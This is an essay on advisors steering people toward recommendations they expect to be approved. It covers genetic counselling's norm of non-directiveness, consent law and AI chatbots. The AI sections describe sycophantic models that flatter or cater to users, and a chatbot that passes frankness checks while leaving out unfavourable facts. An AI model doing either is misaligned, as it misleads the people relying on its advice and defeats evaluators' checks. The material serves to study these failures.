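# Keeping AI advisors from steering users toward recommendations they predict will be approved

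## What is the difference between advising people, pushing them and seeking their approval?

An advisor is a person or an AI system that helps other people make their own choices. Doctors, genetic counsellors, lawyers and financial planners do this, and now chatbots do too. An advisor with any experience can guess how a client will take a piece of advice, and that guess can start to influence the advice. Several professions have rules meant to prevent this. The same problem arises with AI systems because developers train them partly on whether people like their answers.

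Suppose Joan, who is fifty-eight, has a bad knee, and a surgeon has offered to operate next month. She asks an advisor whether to accept. She is leaning toward it because she is tired of the pain and a friend did well with the same operation. But suppose she would do better to wait. Her knee has a fair chance of settling with six months of exercises, the operation carries a small risk of lasting stiffness, and Joan, who gardens on her knees most of the year, would mind stiffness more than pain. The advisor knows all of this, including parts that Joan doesn't.

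The advisor can tell Joan what the operation and the exercises each tend to lead to, and how often, and let her weigh them. The advisor can also make a recommendation, which means saying that one option is better for her. An open recommendation includes its reasons. For example, the advisor might recommend waiting because the exercises may be enough and because kneeling matters so much to her. Joan can check the part about herself, ask questions about the rest, and disagree, and the choice is still hers.

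Directive advice aims instead to bring the person to an option the advisor has chosen. An advisor who has decided that Joan should wait might tell her about the one patient who never walked properly again, brush her questions aside, and book the physiotherapist before she has answered. This is pushing, even though waiting happens to be the better option here and the advisor may mean well.

In all of these cases, the advisor's view of the knee, or of Joan, determines what it says. Sometimes an advisor goes by a forecast of her reaction instead. Approval is a person's favourable reaction to advice, such as agreement, satisfaction or a thumbs-up. An advisor steers when predicted approval determines what it recommends or how it presents the recommendation. One way to steer is catering, which means recommending what the person already wants to hear because she will approve of it. A catering advisor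 sees that Joan wants the operation and tells her to go ahead, but would have recommended waiting if she had leaned that way. The other way is shaping approval, which means choosing wording, emphasis or omissions so that the person comes to approve a recommendation. The advisor already has something to recommend, for good reasons or bad, and tries to win Joan's approval for it, perhaps by dwelling on her friend's recovery and mentioning stiffness only briefly, near the end.

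Shaping approval and directive advice overlap, since much pushing works through careful wording, but each can occur without the other. A surgeon who refuses to operate until Joan has tried the exercises is directive, and may not care whether she likes it. An advisor who has no stake in either option and just wants Joan to leave content with whatever she hears shapes her approval without pushing her toward either one.

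Catering is hard to tell from good advice because Joan's leaning is also evidence about what would be good for her. If she wants the operation because she cannot face another six months of pain, that is a fact about what she values, and a good advisor may change the recommendation on hearing it. An advisor who is catering uses her wish only to predict what will please her, not to judge what would be good for her. The two can look identical from outside, and a single conversation is often not enough to tell which one took place. Gentle wording is also legitimate when it is meant to help a frightened person understand.

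### Avoiding pressure is not enough

Non-directiveness is the professional norm of supporting a person's own decision without guiding it to an outcome the advisor has set. Genetic counsellors, who help people decide about genetic tests and what to do with the results, adopted it partly to separate their work from eugenics. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* notes that the field has no agreed definition of the term. *Non-Directiveness*, a short entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, stresses balanced information without pressure or coercion. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* summarises an older contrast from the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which a directive counsellor defines the client's problem and suggests solutions, while in non-directive counselling the client defines the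 problem and the goals.

These formulas are aimed at advisors who push and, read narrowly, don't cover catering. A counsellor could listen to Joan, hear that she is leaning toward surgery, remark that she seems to know her own mind, and raise nothing that might unsettle her. Joan would have defined the problem and the goal, and the counsellor would have set no outcome and exerted no pressure. But if the counsellor kept quiet about the stiffness because mentioning it would have spoiled a pleasant meeting, the counsellor chose what to tell Joan by predicting what she would approve of.

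Clinicians have seen a version of this problem. In *Ethics in genetic counselling*, Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018) object to counsellors handing over information and then withdrawing, which they compare to abandoning patients when they most need support. They want an active non-directiveness, in which the counsellor may challenge patients to consider important things they have chosen to avoid and takes them through "what if" scenarios. For Joan, that would mean asking what she will do if the knee ends up stiff, or how she would feel about surgery if the exercises worked. Such questions leave the decision with her, but they are often unwelcome, so a counsellor who is catering to her would tend to skip them.

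### Persuasion and manipulation

An advisor who recommends waiting is trying to change Joan's mind, which is not objectionable in itself. People usually distinguish persuading someone with reasons from manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as open about its goal and successful only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it, whereas manipulation undermines the person's ability to deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes awareness, describing manipulation as pursuing a goal by influencing someone who does not fully notice or understand the influence. Roughly, manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning or impairing it.

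Making this more exact is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several rival accounts, two of which bear directly on advice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A standard example is close to Joan's case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, but a surgeon who picks the first to get a yes is relying on an effect that the patient will probably not notice.

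Defenders of such framing reply that some influence is unavoidable, because the surgeon has to say one figure or the other, or at least say one of them first. The encyclopedia answers by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another but still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This answer seems right as a reason not to exploit the order of the figures, but it leaves open which one an honest surgeon should say first.

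Defining manipulation as hidden influence also leaves out cases that look like manipulation. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a physician lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the physician, and the patient, intimidated, takes it to keep the relationship good. The patient can see what the physician is doing. Because of cases like this, some philosophers count pressure as a separate form of manipulation, and others doubt that a single definition can cover every case.

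The other useful account treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it is focused on what matters less to the choice. An advisor can therefore manipulate someone with true statements by misdirecting their attention. Everything Joan hears about her friend's splendid recovery may be accurate, but it may still leave her thinking about the friend when she should be thinking about stiffness.

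Shaping approval will usually count as manipulation on one of these accounts. Catering fits them less well, because the advisor who tells Joan to go ahead gives her no new belief and may have no wish to deceive her. A third proposal, from Michael Klenk, handles catering better. Klenk's manipulator is careless, using a method of influence without regard for whether it shows the other person any reasons. The catering advisor would have said "go ahead" whatever the state of Joan's knee, so the answer gives her no information about it, though she naturally takes it as informed support.

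Carelessness matters for AI too, because a system may have no plan to deceive, or none that anyone can establish. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation by AI along four dimensions: the incentives that training creates, the system's intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm it does. They count a system as having intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective, and they leave open whether it has anything like a mind. For them, a system has an incentive for any behaviour that raises its score in training, even if no designer wanted that behaviour, though the system may not act on the incentive.

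The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people think it can be wrong to manipulate someone even for her own benefit, which is why showing that a nudge helps people does not settle whether it is acceptable. If the advisor tricks Joan into waiting, she has reason to complain about being tricked even though waiting is the better option for her.

### Why approval and benefit come apart

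Benefit is how well the advice serves the person, judged by what matters to her over the time the choice affects. For Joan, it depends largely on whether she can kneel in her garden two years from now. Approval is often a fair guide to benefit, because people rightly dislike advice that is muddled, rude or doesn't answer their question. But Joan asked for advice because there were things she did not know, and the same gaps make it hard for her to judge parts of the answer, such as whether the odds were correct.

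This makes satisfaction figures hard to interpret. In June 2026 a survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too helpful or not helpful at all. A quarter of all US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. They can report that the answer felt useful, but they may never find out whether it was right.

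Timing widens the gap, because Joan forms her opinion of the advice at the end of the conversation, while any stiffness would come months later. An advisor who seeks her approval that day doesn't have to face her opinion of the advice two years later. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on a passage by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described sycophants as people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" regardless of what follows.

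People like agreement. The clearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that did not. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants across the research often called the endorsing models "objective" or "honest", so they were not knowingly choosing flattery.

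The experiment measured judgments and intentions immediately after a chat. It did not follow the disputes to see who ended up better off, and some participants may have been in the right. It also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition. But it does show that people can prefer advice that leaves them less inclined to examine their own part in a dispute, and an advisor that learned from their ratings would give them more of it.

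### AI advisors and sycophancy

Most AI advisors are currently chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies. Developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. People ask them much the same questions they ask professionals and friends. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of them. Of those conversations, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers,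 found that health was the most common of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. June figures from Pew Research Center show that 22% of US adults use chatbots for information about treatments and 15% for help deciding whether to see a doctor. An earlier survey, reported in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), found that one adult in ten uses them for emotional support.

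Researchers usually call an AI advisor's catering to its user sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with, flatters or affirms the user more than the facts warrant. Early work mostly looked for agreement with false statements. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues for a wider definition that requires no factual error. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic when it shifts toward a belief, preference or self-view that the user has revealed, in a way that compromises independent judgment or needed correction. Warmth does not count, and neither does agreement that the model would have reached anyway. The wider definition suits personal advice, where there is often no fact to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong and is told she did what was right for her, which contradicts what she said but still flatters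 her.

Sycophancy is easy to mistake for good service. Agreeable answers look cooperative and kind, as *Institutional AI* (2026) points out, so they pass ordinary tests of helpfulness. Researchers also see only the answers and have to infer what produced them. A model can cater to Joan without predicting her reaction if training has favoured replies that people in her position tend to like.

The word "sycophancy" also covers only part of steering. To detect it, Anthropic checks, among other things, whether its model will push back and speak frankly regardless of what the user wants to hear. A chatbot that told Joan to wait, against her wishes, could do well on such a check even if it won her over by leaving out how often the exercises fail.

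## Why did genetic counsellors adopt non-directiveness, and do they practise it?

Genetic counselling began under suspicion of eugenics, the movement to improve the human species through selective breeding. Eugenicists had relied on the science of heredity for decades, and Houtz and Mueller (2025), in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, describe how geneticists supplied much of the theory. In the United States, supporters of the movement used sterilisation, immigration limits and marriage laws to prevent the birth of people they considered defective, including many who were blind, deaf or intellectually disabled. When heredity clinics began advising individual couples in the 1940s, their staff needed to show that they were not practising eugenics.

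The geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counselling" in 1947. He described it as "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations", and feared that people would reject it if it looked like a technique of eugenics. Reed explained hereditary risks to parents clearly, told them they were not to blame, and earned a reputation for letting families decide. But he also believed in preventing disability, and hoped that information about risk would influence whether his clients had children. Part of his practice would look doubtful under the later norm of non-directiveness.

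That norm came from psychotherapy. In *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942), Carl Rogers started from the premise that a counsellor has no special wisdom about how other people should live and can only help them work it out. He also warned that a counsellor who directs a client in a single meeting may come away satisfied, but only because the counsellor doesn't see the confusion, dependency and resentment that follow. Early guidelines for non-directive therapy turned Rogers's humility into prohibitions, so that counsellors were not to state opinions, answer questions or express feelings directly. Wolff and Jung (1995), in *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling*, consider this a misreading, since Rogers never wanted the counsellor to be a mirror or a neutral conveyor of facts.

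Psychologists and social workers from Rogers's tradition brought non-directiveness into American genetics clinics, and it suited the counsellors already there. Many of them were biologists who had never learned the physician's habit of telling patients what to do. The first master's programme opened at Sarah Lawrence College in 1969, and most of its early graduates and their colleagues elsewhere were women, who seem to have been less inclined than male geneticists to give instructions. After prenatal screening was introduced and the Supreme Court legalised abortion across the United States in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), a prenatal diagnosis could lead to a termination, and often did. Counsellors could separate their work from state control of reproduction by insisting that the decision belonged to the client.

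Rogers's idea changed when genetic counsellors adopted it. Chańska (2022), in *The principle of nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, points out that Rogers thought clients already know, at some level, what is good for them, and that nobody else can know it. A therapist who believes this has no advice to hold back. Genetic counsellors, however, know a great deal that clients don't, and may well have a view about which choice is better. For them non-directiveness requires restraint, which is harder to keep up and to check.

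By the mid-1980s clinical geneticists in many countries had accepted non-directiveness as a norm. Dorothy Wertz and John Fletcher surveyed medical geneticists in 19 countries, and in most of these countries more than three quarters said they were committed to it. Söhner, Rolfes and colleagues (2022) interviewed veterans of German genetic counselling about the years 1970 to 2010 for *Nicht-Direktivität als Leitkategorie in der humangenetischen Beratung in zeithistorischer Betrachtung*. They found that the veterans had valued their clients' autonomy at the time, not only in hindsight.

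But when geneticists in the 19-country survey were also asked about their goals, all of them named helping individuals decide, 97% named preventing genetic disease, 74% improving the nation's health, and 54% reducing the number of carriers. The first goal is hard to reconcile with the last, since some clients will decide to have children who carry the gene. Wolff and Jung suspected that the term "non-directiveness" survived without a definition partly because it hid this conflict and partly because it protected the profession. Nobody could accuse a non-directive counsellor of eugenics, so few counsellors had much reason to examine what the word meant.

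### What codes and laws require

The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), the American professional body, adopted its *Code of Ethics* in 1992 and lists April 2017 as the latest revision. In the code, the society asks counsellors to enable "informed decisions, free of coercion" by giving clients the necessary facts and clarifying the alternatives and their likely consequences. The code does not use the word "non-directive". An NSGC task force also left the term out of its 2006 definition of genetic counselling. Chańska reads this omission as an attempt to end an argument without settling it.

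Freedom from coercion does not rule out steering, because a counsellor could mention the frightening outcomes first and the mild ones last without coercing anyone. Other clauses in the code address steering more closely. Counsellors must seek out balanced and accurate information, disclose anything that may influence their judgment, refer clients elsewhere when their own values get in the way, and not exploit clients for personal, professional or institutional advantage. No clause forbids telling clients what they want to hear. A counsellor who did so might even cite the clause on respecting clients' "inclinations" in defence, although leaving out an unwelcome fact would still breach the duty to provide the necessary facts.

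Section 10 of Germany's Genetic Diagnosis Act and article 21 of Switzerland's Federal Act on Human Genetic Testing require non-directive counselling for prenatal tests, tests connected with family planning, and presymptomatic tests, which look for a disease before the person has any signs of it. For a diagnostic test, which looks for the cause of symptoms a patient already has, doctors must explain the test and obtain consent but need only offer genetic counselling. In *'It's a nightmare'*, a 2023 interview study with geneticists in both countries, some participants thought the lighter rules for diagnostic tests left them free to make recommendations, while others did not draw this distinction between tests.

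Professional bodies have rejected the view, held by some writers, that non-directiveness requires a counsellor to order any test an informed client asks for. They agree that clinicians should not test a fetus so that parents can choose its sex, and should generally not test children for adult-onset diseases unless something useful can be done in childhood or the test would be in the child's interest. Clients choose among acceptable options, but the profession has some say over which options are acceptable.

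### What happens in the consultation

Rogers remarked in 1942 that counsellors of every kind tend to consider themselves non-coercive and non-directive. To test whether genetic counsellors were right about themselves, Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, coded transcripts of 131 consultations by 11 counsellors in Britain. They counted three kinds of statement as directive: advice, evaluations (views on what the client did, thought or felt) and selective reinforcement (encouraging some of those things and not others). The raters agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure allows for agreement by chance.

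The average consultation contained about thirteen directive remarks: 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluative statements and 1.7 reinforcing ones. None of the 11 counsellors described their own style as "not at all" directive, so they were more aware of their directiveness than Rogers might have expected. Half of the clients who faced a decision felt that the counsellor had steered them.

Michie and colleagues found no association between the coded statements, the counsellors' descriptions of themselves and the clients' reports. Clients whose consultations contained more advice were no more likely to feel steered. None of the three measures was associated with how anxious clients were, how satisfied they were with the information, or whether the consultation had met their expectations. The sample was modest, so the study could have missed weak links, but its results suggest that a clinic could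 not use satisfaction scores to identify directive counsellors.

Sessions with more of the coded statements lasted longer and brought up more social and emotional issues, but counsellors followed up fewer of the client's concerns. Counsellors gave more advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status and to clients they judged to be very worried. Those clients may have asked for more advice, but this is unclear from the study's abstract. If they didn't, the people least able to argue with a professional were getting the most direction. Training in counselling may not make counsellors less directive, since those who had received it made more evaluative statements than the others.

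A member of the team told Julia Hinde, reporting for *Times Higher Education*, that only a purist would aim for complete non-directiveness, which was "probably impossible and possibly undesirable". He said that clients who could tell the counsellor had an opinion did not feel pushed to follow it. This is consistent with half of them feeling steered, since people can notice which way an advisor leans without feeling pushed.

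Chańska objects that counting directive statements treats every suggestion, instruction and recommendation alike, whatever its content, and ignores both what the counsellor intended and whether the client's decision changed. A counsellor who urges a client to tell her sister about a family cancer risk would add one to the count, as would a counsellor who urges a client to end a pregnancy. Chańska is right that the figure of 5.8 can't show that counsellors broke their own norm. The clients' reports of feeling steered are harder to dismiss because they concern the influence itself, though they don't prove it either. The count would also miss a counsellor who slanted a consultation by leaving information out.

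### What counsellors think the word means

A norm is hard to measure when the people who hold it disagree about what it requires. In *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (2022), Chańska and Grunt-Mejer surveyed 35 clinical geneticists, nearly a third of all those in Poland. Twenty-five called non-directiveness very important and nine called it important. But when asked which of six things a counsellor might do were directive, they didn't agree unanimously on any of them. Thirty said it was directive to tell a patient not to end her pregnancy, 27 to answer a patient who asks "What would you do if you were in my position, doctor?", and 25 to keep some information from her. The fewest, 23, said it was directive to give her an overly optimistic or pessimistic account of the diagnosis.

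So more of these doctors objected to telling a patient honestly what they would do than to slanting the diagnosis. Slanting it seems worse, because a patient who hears what her doctor would do knows it is an opinion and can discount it, but she can't correct for a gloomy description that she takes as fact.

The Polish survey also shows how a doctor can take the choice away from a patient without giving directive advice, by declining to refer her. In 2016, when the survey was conducted, Polish law allowed abortion for severe fetal conditions only with a medical certificate and did not define "severe". Patients also had to consult a geneticist before invasive prenatal testing. Many of the geneticists surveyed were inclined to refuse what fell outside their own idea of the medical standard.

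The 20 geneticists in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* disagreed even more widely. Eichinger and colleagues interviewed ten in each country between February 2020 and April 2021 about genome sequencing in children. Their interview guide had no question about non-directiveness, but 18 of the 20 discussed it at length. Some took it to mean presenting the facts in neutral words and leaving the decision to the parents. Others took it to mean testing the parents' reasoning, reaching a shared conclusion with them, or giving an opinion if asked and then accepting whatever the parents chose. The most permissive thought doctors could recommend a choice as long as they didn't command it. One of these geneticists said that a test is sometimes "offered a bit more strongly", but that they would write that it "is offered", never that it "is indicated",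 because the second phrase tells people they have to do it.

These meanings conflict. A doctor at the neutral end would regard a strongly worded offer as a breach of the norm, while the doctor making the offer believes he or she is keeping it. Geneticists under similar laws hold all of these views, but interviews with 20 volunteers can't establish how common each one is. Some versions also contain a bias that their holders may not notice. One geneticist described challenging people who say no. Challenging clients can help them think, but a counsellor who challenges only refusals is pushing clients toward acceptance.

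Counsellors who avoid giving advice often hint instead. In a 2001 study of the language of prenatal sessions, Judith Benkendorf and colleagues found that counsellors relied on indirect speech, with phrases such as "some people" or "most people". This helped build rapport and hid the counsellor's own view, but it could also make it harder to find out what the particular client needed. Similarly, when parents asked "What would you do?", some of the geneticists in *'It's a nightmare'* replied with what other parents had chosen. Such a reply may in effect be a recommendation without reasons, though it sounds like information, and the geneticist chooses which parents to mention.

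### Kessler's answer

A counsellor who takes non-directiveness to mean saying as little as possible can follow it without helping the client. The psychologist Seymour Kessler spent much of the 1990s arguing against that reading. In 1992 he described directive and non-directive counselling as two strategies of persuasion, the first aimed at influencing what clients do and the second at influencing how they think. He preferred the second because it leads to less conflict, but he saw a use for both and thought that either one works badly when followed rigidly. He also suspected that some directiveness was just poor interviewing.

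In a second essay, from 1997, Kessler defined non-directive counselling as whatever strengthens clients' autonomy and their ability to direct themselves, which can include advice. Counsellors are directive when they use deception, threat or coercion to undermine the client's capacity to decide. By this definition, a counsellor who refuses to answer a frightened client's question is not practising non-directive counselling. Non-directive counselling takes skill, because the counsellor has to find out how the client is reasoning before trying to strengthen that reasoning.

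Counsellors of this school ask what clients value, help them see what each option would mean, point to facts they have passed over, try to calm unfounded fears, and question choices that seem irrational. Mary White, who developed one version of this approach in 1997, called it dialogue. Wolff and Jung add a procedure for risks the client hasn't asked about. If a client mentions a relative's illness that suggests she may carry a gene for a serious illness, the counsellor first tells her that more information exists and discusses what having it might mean for her, then gives the details only if she wants them. Wolff and Jung also borrow a distinction between process and content from the therapist Germain Lietaer. A counsellor may influence the process by encouraging the client to explore her own experience, but may not influence the content by rewarding attitudes the counsellor favours.

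The distinction is useful but rather fragile. Chańska observes that the approach makes the counsellor judge what counts as a rational decision, even if the client is free to choose any option. A counsellor who finds one option hard to understand will find more flaws in the reasoning behind it.

Recent observations in British clinics show counsellors practising non-directiveness. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, by Doheny and colleagues, draws on consultations observed between 2018 and 2020 with 15 people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. Each child of a parent with the gene has a one in two chance of inheriting it. A predictive test tells healthy people whether they will develop the disease, but the result changes little about their medical care. Most patients arrived wanting the test, and the counsellors used non-directive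 questions to challenge them. One patient, Susan, had lost her mother the year before. Her counsellor realised after the first meeting that they had not discussed this, sent a letter raising the possibility of postponing the test, and at the next appointment asked whether it was something she wanted to think about "or not".

This involves much more than handing over a leaflet, and it leaves the decision with Susan. But patients can't get the test without the clinic's support, so they have a reason to give answers they predict the counsellor will approve of. Earlier research by Srikant Sarangi and colleagues suggested that patients in such clinics do shape their replies to fit what counts as a good reason. All but one of the 15 patients went on to take the test, which may mean that they had thought it through or that they knew what to say. The counsellors were also unusually interested in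 the social side of genetics, so other clinics may probe less well.

### Objections from inside the profession

Many counsellors think neutrality is impossible. The German and Swiss geneticists said that they revealed their views through the facts they selected, their choice of words, their faces and their gestures. In the Netherlands, *The standard of neutrality during genetic counselling* (1997) examined what counsellors said in 30 sessions for signs of bias. The study was prompted by a similar concern that neutrality may be hard to achieve where values differ and change. Trying to look neutral can also mislead clients. Shiloh and Saxe found in 1989 that the more neutral clients thought their counsellor was, the higher they rated their own genetic risk, regardless of the actual risk. They suggested that clients took neutrality as a sign of concealed bad news.

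Angus Clarke, a clinical geneticist, took the objection further in 1991. He wrote that non-directive counselling about prenatal diagnosis "is inevitably a sham", because the offer of a test already suggests what a sensible couple would do with the result, and that the counsellor then hands all the moral responsibility to the parents. Disability advocates have made a related objection, which has some historical support. Houtz and Mueller report that from the beginning people justified prenatal testing partly by the money that terminations would save.

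The first complaint doesn't defeat Kessler's version of the norm, which never required counsellors to have no influence. One of the German and Swiss geneticists told parents his or her opinion at once, reasoning that they would read one into anything the doctor said, and that an open opinion can at least be put in context. Clarke's point is harder to answer, because a counsellor can be scrupulously fair about a choice that somebody else has already framed. Wolff and Jung concede that no style of counselling can resolve it, since it concerns what a health system is trying to achieve by offering the test.

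Another complaint is that non-directiveness abandons people who can't cope. One geneticist in the German and Swiss interviews called it "cruel for the patient". Parents with a very ill child often want to know what the doctor would do. Some geneticists never answer, and others answer when the parents seem helpless or are short of time. When Chinese health professionals played patients in the training described in *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, they felt that guidance was crucial to deciding, but they were reluctant to give any when they played the professional.

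Counsellors can give these parents a good answer. One geneticist interviewed by Eichinger and colleagues tells parents what he or she would probably do, then explains that it may not be the best decision for their family and that nobody can be sure without having been in their place. The geneticist said this takes about five minutes, which no one pays for. That lack of payment may explain as well as any theory why counsellors fall back on a flat refusal or a quick answer.

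Non-directiveness may also reflect one culture's idea of autonomy, in which people decide best when others don't interfere. A participant in the Chinese training said that families of children with disabilities get too little social support, and that counsellors therefore sometimes tell couples plainly not to have such a child. The lack of support is a real consideration, but a counsellor could explain it without telling the couple what to decide. Chańska thinks the narrow, hands-off reading of the norm is largely an American habit, and that critics' objections to it don't apply to broader versions.

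More worryingly, the direction in which counsellors steer clients varies with local culture. Research that Chańska and Grunt-Mejer review found German counsellors leaning against abortion and Portuguese ones suggesting it. Within Germany, counsellors from the former East were more directive than those from the West and more accepting of termination. Clients with the same genes and values might therefore get different advice in different places. This is evidence of how far counsellors fall short of non-directiveness, but also a fairly good argument for having it as a norm.

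The objection that has most changed professional opinion is that non-directiveness suits treatable conditions badly. Non-directiveness developed when a genetic diagnosis usually led to no treatment and the main decision was whether to have a child. Now a test may show that a patient needs frequent cancer screening or that a newborn can be treated with an effective drug. One geneticist in the German and Swiss interviews said that staying non-directive about tumours or spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infancy, would go against their conscience. As early as 1995, Wolff and Jung thought that a counsellor must tell a client about a family history of polyposis coli, which leads to preventable bowel cancer, but should respect a wish not to know about Huntington's disease.

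In a paper published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, Leila Jamal, a genetic counsellor and bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and two colleagues proposed that counsellors should be free to make recommendations. The review *Pregnancy Planning and Genetic Testing* explains that the proposal combines a broader understanding of autonomy with duties to benefit clients and avoid harming them. Jamal told NSGC Perspectives, in *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, that the need for this is clearest in cancer genetics, where patients face a great deal of data, and wherever clinicians order unsuitable tests. She thinks counsellors have a duty to tell patients what the evidence shows and how others in the same situation have fared, and should assert their expertise when that is clearly in the patient's interest, but she does not want them to insist. Patients may still choose otherwise,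 and the shared decision is still valuable when they do.

Chańska accepts the part about cancer and calls such advice a professional obligation, but she objects to building a general ethic for the profession on it. She argues that autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm and justice often conflict, and that a counsellor can't tell from a list of four values which should take priority in a given case. She also fears that genetic counsellors would lose what distinguishes them from other clinicians who can explain a test. Jamal might answer that counsellors already face those conflicts and that a framework at least makes them argue openly. Jamal does expect counsellors to disagree with each other more often, and considers that healthy.

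Both sides accept that recommendations are appropriate in some cases and not in others, and much of this dispute is about which cases. Eichinger and colleagues would allow recommendations when a result is likely to guide treatment, as in familial cancers and inherited heart disease. They would keep non-directiveness for reproductive choices and for predictive tests where medicine can do little before symptoms begin, because those decisions depend heavily on personal values. This division seems about right, and it is close to the one German and Swiss law already makes between kinds of test.

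Non-directiveness is still hard to maintain in the decisions where the norm asks counsellors to hold back, because they have their strongest opinions about those decisions. The geneticists themselves reported departing from the norm there. One admitted to pushing "a bit" when the parents of a small disabled child were planning another and, in the geneticist's view, had not understood what lay ahead. Another generally counselled non-directively but spoke up when he or she found a termination ethically unjustified.

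## What rules do other advising professions set against steering?

Genetic counsellors still argue about whether they may recommend anything. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers mostly don't argue about this, because their professions let them tell clients which option they think is better. Clients tend to want this. Research for the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, found that people would like to hear about a few suitable options and which one the doctor believes is best for them (*Attitudes towards consent and decision making*, 2018).

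These professions instead restrict practices closely related to the recommendation. Balance rules cover what else the client must hear, initiative rules cover who may raise an option, and interest rules cover who gains from the advice. Candour rules cover whether the advisor may withhold an honest opinion because the client won't like it.

### Balance

The leading British case on balanced advice began with a doctor's prediction of what her patients would choose. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and 9 to 10% of their vaginal deliveries involve shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk. McLellan later told the court that a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she raised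 the risk "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in women's interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared, and was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

McLellan left out a fact so that her patients would keep accepting the delivery she recommended. Nothing in the judgment suggests that she gained by it, and she seems to have believed she was protecting them.

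The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the doctor's silence, and some obstetricians did. They also held that Montgomery had voiced worries about the baby's size but had never asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court reversed them in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, where Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient "aware of any material risks involved in any recommended treatment", and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. A percentage can't settle whether a risk is material, and the judges cite an Australian patient for whom a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more than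 usual because she was already blind in the other.

Under this test, the surer a doctor is that a fact would change the patient's mind, the harder it is to justify withholding it as immaterial. McLellan's forecast of Montgomery's reaction also helped Montgomery win the case. Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known, and the judges found the best evidence of this in McLellan's testimony that Montgomery "would have no doubt requested" one.

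Doctors may still withhold a risk if they reasonably think that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and they need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear she would rather not. They may not use the first exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise. The judgment does allow doctors to recommend an option. Kerr and Reed describe it as the doctor's responsibility to explain why she thinks one option is medically preferable, once the patient knows the considerations on each side. McLellan could have argued for a vaginal delivery after telling her patient about the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck.

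The judges considered several objections, including that consultations are too short for this discussion and that doctors will practise defensively. On time, they answered that the law needs to make doctors have the discussion even when they are hurried or reluctant to talk. That is a fair reply to a doctor who says nothing, but it is less help to one who has ten minutes to cover a long list of risks, although the judges did add that bombarding a patient with technical detail doesn't fulfil the duty.

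The GMC's *Decision making and consent*, in force since November 2020, applies much the same approach to everyday practice. Doctors who recommend an option must give their reasons, describe reasonable alternatives (including doing nothing), and "must not put pressure on a patient to accept your advice". They should also be aware of how their own preferences may affect their language. As in *Montgomery*, they may withhold information only to prevent serious harm, which the GMC says must be more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing something else. A doctor therefore may not leave out a risk to get the patient's consent or to avoid a difficult conversation.

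That last prohibition covers catering only when it works by omitting information. A doctor could describe every option fairly and then recommend the one the patient seemed to want without breaking the rule.

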